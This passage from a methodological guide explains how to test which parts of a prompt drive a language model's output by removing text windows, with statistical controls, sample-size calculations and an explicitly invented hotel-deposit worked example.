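The amount of text removed should match what the user wants to find out. Someone who suspects that "must" instead of "should" made a model refuse needs to test single words. Someone who wants to know where a date came from should test sentences, because a sentence is usually the smallest piece of text that states a fact. Testing an instruction may require removing a whole section, because examples in the section may still convey the instruction if only one sentence is removed.

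The earlier comparison of words and sentences on BoolQ gives some support for using sentences to study facts. But no experiment has shown that matching the unit to the question makes explanations more faithful.

### Measure the variation with nothing removed

A model that samples its responses can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a user removes a window and gets a different response, the removal may not have caused the change.

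Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, address this with Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA). It tests each word as follows:

1. Draw a set of responses to the original prompt and another set after changing the word. The example code draws 40 responses for each.
2. Convert every response to an embedding.
3. Take twice the average distance between responses from different sets, and subtract the average distance within each set. The result is called the energy distance.
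4. Shuffle the responses between the two sets 500 times and calculate the energy distance again each time.

The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one. It estimates how often a distance this large would occur if changing the word had no effect.

In an example about clinical advice, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, but a heat map would still have shaded them darkest.

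DBSA replaces words with near-synonyms, so it measures sensitivity to wording. The same test would work for removing a window of text. But DBSA averages the p-values from several synonyms, and an average of p-values is not a valid p-value, so someone adapting the method should test each change separately. Rauba and colleagues leave testing at several levels, such as tokens and sentences, to future work, partly because results at different levels aren't independent.

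The result also depends on how the user compares responses. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) tested the effect of adding eight instructions, such as "Act as a doctor", to a healthcare question. Three of the eight had a significant effect when the responses were compared using one embedding model, and all eight did with each of three others.

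Scoring a fixed response by its log-probability avoids sampling noise, but rounding can still change the score slightly from run to run. The user should score the full prompt several times and ignore removal effects smaller than the differences between those scores.

### How many responses to draw

Suppose the user wants to know whether a removal changes how often a model refuses a request. To detect a change in the rate from p1 to p2, each version of the prompt needs about n responses, where

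n = (zα/2 + zβ)² × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / (p1 − p2)²

This formula comes from an online calculator by Select Statistics, a consultancy. Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm, β is the chance of missing a real change, and the z terms are the matching values from the normal distribution. With α at 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the change (80% power), they are 1.96 and 0.84. For a fall from 50% to 40%:

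n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.1² ≈ 385

*Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from Cambridge's MRC CBU, gives a similar figure of 389, but only 95 for a fall from 50% to 30%.

Testing 50 windows at the 5% level would produce 2.5 false alarms on average even if none of the windows mattered. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. With 50 windows, each test uses a 0.1% threshold, which raises the first z value to 3.29 and n to about 837. Testing all 50 windows and the full prompt would then take about 42,700 responses.

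Effects are harder to detect with small windows, because each window has a smaller effect and there are more of them to test. For example, suppose every token in a 200-token prompt contributes equally to a behaviour, and removing 16 tokens lowers the behaviour's rate from 50% to 40%. The figures in the table are for side-by-side windows and don't account for the last one, which may be shorter.

| Window size | Windows | Fall in the rate (percentage points) | Responses per version, one test | Responses per version, with Bonferroni |
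|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 40 | 17 | 24 |
| 16 | 13 | 10 | 385 | 683 |
| 4 | 50 | 2.5 | About 6,300 | About 13,600 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.625 | About 100,000 | About 260,000 |

Most of the increase comes from the smaller effects. The number of responses needed varies inversely with the square of the effect, so an effect one sixteenth as large needs roughly 256 times as many. Correcting for 200 tests multiplies the number by only 2.6. If a single word caused the whole 10-point fall, testing one token at a time would take 994 responses per version, not much more than the 683 needed at 16 tokens.

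The effect of a short piece of text can also be harder to detect in a long prompt. Rauba and colleagues tested their eight instructions with prompts of 100 to 900 tokens. At each length up to 700 tokens, two to five of the instructions had a significant effect, but none did at 800 or 900. The results at shorter lengths were irregular, so 800 tokens is unlikely to be a general limit.

Testing in two rounds requires fewer responses. The user could draw 300 responses for each of 50 windows, then test only the three windows with the largest falls. With a correction for three tests, the second round needs 513 new responses for each of those windows and for the full prompt. The total is about 17,100 responses, less than half the number needed to test every window fully. If only one window mattered and it caused a 10-point fall, it would reach the second round about 95% of the time. The second round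 needs new responses because the leading windows' first-round results are probably due partly to luck.

### Try several sizes and shift the starting points

The earlier tennis-ball experiment showed that one window size isn't enough. Sizes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens cover the range from part of a word to a short paragraph.

Shifting the starting points reduces the chance that a boundary cuts an important phrase in two. If the stride is half the window size w, at least one window will contain any given phrase of up to w/2 + 1 tokens, which is 9 tokens for a 16-token window and 33 for a 64-token window. For a 200-token prompt, all four sizes take about 330 model calls in total, which is practical if each call only scores an existing response.

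Trying more window sizes also means running more tests, and the correction for multiple testing should count all of them. Bonferroni is still valid, but stricter than necessary because overlapping windows give related results.

### Compare each removal with random spans

In a neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that AI explanations have a similar problem, because many methods produce plausible explanations even for neural networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a specific alternative.

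In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal states of the language model BERT. At every layer, the classifiers did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights.

For a removal effect, the main alternative is that removing any text of the same length would have done as much. To test this, the user removes B random spans and calculates

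p = (1 + number of random spans with at least as large an effect) / (B + 1)

With B random spans, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 spans and 0.0099 for 100. To pass the 0.1% threshold for 50 windows, the user needs at least 999 random spans.

ICE, published by Basu and Chakraborty in March 2026, uses the same formula with random sets of tokens. It measures how much of the model's score survives when only the tokens chosen by an explanation remain:

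retention = (score with only those tokens − score with no text) / (full score − score with no text)

In the paper's example, a model scores a film review 0.78 for positivity. The score is 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are kept and 0.50 when all the text is removed, so the two words retain 79% of the signal. If they beat 46 of 50 random pairs, their win rate is 92%, which the paper describes as strong faithfulness. But the p-value is (1 + 4)/51, or about 0.10, which isn't significant at the 5% level. Fifty random sets can be enough when results are averaged over 500 texts, as in most of the study, but a single prompt needs more.

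ICE corrects for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 10%. This correction is more lenient than Bonferroni, so it suits a first round that only selects candidates.

ICE also shows that the amount of text kept can change which explanation method does better. Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations of how GPT-2 classified German texts. When they raised the share of tokens kept from 10% to 50%, the win rate of attention-based explanations rose from 47% to 67%, while that of gradient-based explanations fell from 55% to 42%.

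Removing random tokens is not an ideal control for removing a window, because it leaves many more gaps in the text. Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, removed whole passages instead. They took 64 questions that a model had previously answered correctly with a particular passage and incorrectly without it. In new runs, removing that passage lowered accuracy by 77.6 percentage points. For 59 of the questions, they could also remove a second passage of similar length that didn't contain the answer. Accuracy on those 59 was 96.0% without the second passage and 14.7% without the first, so the shorter prompt can't explain the drop.

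The effect is unusually large because Vohra and colleagues chose questions that had shown a strong contrast in earlier runs. In their broader comparisons, accuracy was 29 to 31 points higher when the prompt included the important passage, although those prompts also differed in other ways.

They chose the questions before making the new model calls. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces a model's earlier replies in a conversation with neutral text. It also selects its 300 cases before running a control in which the neutral text has as many words as the original replies. Choosing cases in advance prevents researchers from picking those that give the result they want.

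If the user slides a window across the whole prompt, the other windows can serve as controls. But the highest-scoring window will outscore them by definition, so the user should confirm the result on a reworded prompt. Large windows also leave few controls, since a 200-token prompt fits only three non-overlapping 64-token windows, including the one being tested. As a control, the user could instead remove several shorter spans with the same total length, though this leaves more gaps in the text.

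### Remove promising pieces together, then test each alone

A piece may score zero because other pieces say the same thing, as in the earlier experiment with documents that repeated a fact. The user should therefore remove the highest-scoring pieces together, along with any text that repeats them, even if that text scored zero. Testing every pair among ten candidates takes 45 removals. The search methods in the previous section can help when there are too many combinations to try.

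The user should then keep each candidate with the question and remove everything else. Méloux and colleagues show why this helps with a small example. An input is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Three explanations reproduce the output: only A matters, only B matters, or both do. Choosing the simplest doesn't identify the right one, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. But if the input is 0, setting either component to 1 changes the output to 1, so both matter.

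A and B may be two statements of the same fact in a prompt. If removing both changes the answer and restoring either one brings back the original answer, the user should report that either is enough to produce it, because naming only one would be arbitrary.

### Use a second replacement and report the settings

Deletion and replacement have different side effects, so a result that holds for both is more convincing. Because ICE's results sometimes differed widely between the two, Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both and treating any gap as a measure of uncertainty.

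The second replacement has to be one the model can handle. When GPT-2 classified film reviews, attention-based explanations had a win rate of 60% with deletion but only 13% with a token meaning "unknown word". Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low figure to degenerate outputs. Neutral text of the same length is usually safer.

The report should give the window sizes, strides, replacements, number of tests and scoring method, and any effects that disappeared in later steps. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can choose a setup that favours the explanation they prefer. Reporting the setup lets readers see this choice but doesn't prevent it.

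To measure how much the ranking changed between window sizes, the user can score each token at each size by averaging the effects of all the windows that contained it. The user can then calculate the rank correlation between the token scores at two sizes, which is 1 if the orders are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

### An invented 200-token prompt

Suppose a guest at a small hotel asks on 10 May whether they can get their deposit back, and the model answers "No". This prompt and all the results below are invented. The prompt has 200 tokens:

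- Tokens 41–52, in the booking terms, say that deposits are not refundable after 1 May.
- Tokens 81–92, in a reminder email, say the same thing in different words.
- Tokens 137–152 discuss exceptions for illness.
- Tokens 177–200 contain the question and a request to answer yes or no.

The user wants to know which fact the answer depends on, so the natural unit to remove is a sentence. They keep the last 24 tokens fixed because these contain the question, and removing it would change the task. With the full prompt, the log-odds of "No" are 3.0, a probability of 95%. Repeated scoring changes the log-odds by at most 0.05.

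| What the user removes | Removal effect in log-odds | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token at a time | −0.3 to +0.2 | No single token is essential |
| 4 tokens, stride 2 | −0.5 to +0.3 | No phrase of up to three tokens is essential |
| 16 tokens, stride 8 | −1.0 to +0.3, lowest for tokens 137–152 | Neither deposit sentence is essential alone, and the text about illness may count against the answer |
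| 64 tokens, side by side | +0.3, −0.2 and −0.9 | No clear support for the answer in any one window |
| 64 tokens, starting at token 33 | +4.1 | Something in tokens 33–96 matters |
| Both deposit sentences | +4.0 | The answer depends on having at least one of them |
| Everything except the question and one deposit sentence | +0.2 or −0.1, depending on the sentence | Either sentence is enough |
| Both deposit sentences, replaced with neutral text | +3.8 | The result doesn't depend on using deletion |
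| Tokens 137–152, replaced with neutral text | −0.1 | The earlier effect of −1.0 may be a side effect of deletion |

The starting point matters for the 64-token windows. With side-by-side windows, a boundary after token 64 separates the two deposit sentences, so each removal leaves one of them in place. The window that starts at token 33 contains both sentences, so removing it removes them together.

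As a control, the user removes 199 random pairs of 12-token spans, one pair at a time, avoiding the deposit sentences. The largest effect is 0.7, so the p-value for removing both sentences is 1/200, or 0.005. The effect is therefore unusual for the amount of text removed. But the user chose the pair after seeing results from the same prompt, so they should repeat the test with different wording.

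None of the four window sizes gives a satisfactory explanation. The three smallest miss the redundant evidence, and the results at 64 tokens depend on where the windows start. The user should report the two sentences as a pair and note that either one is enough.

If the two sentences had been 100 tokens apart, no 64-token window would have contained both, and the sweep would have shown only small effects. Removing everything except the question would still have had a large effect, about +3.8. Seeing this, the user would have known to look for repeated facts before concluding that the prompt didn't matter.
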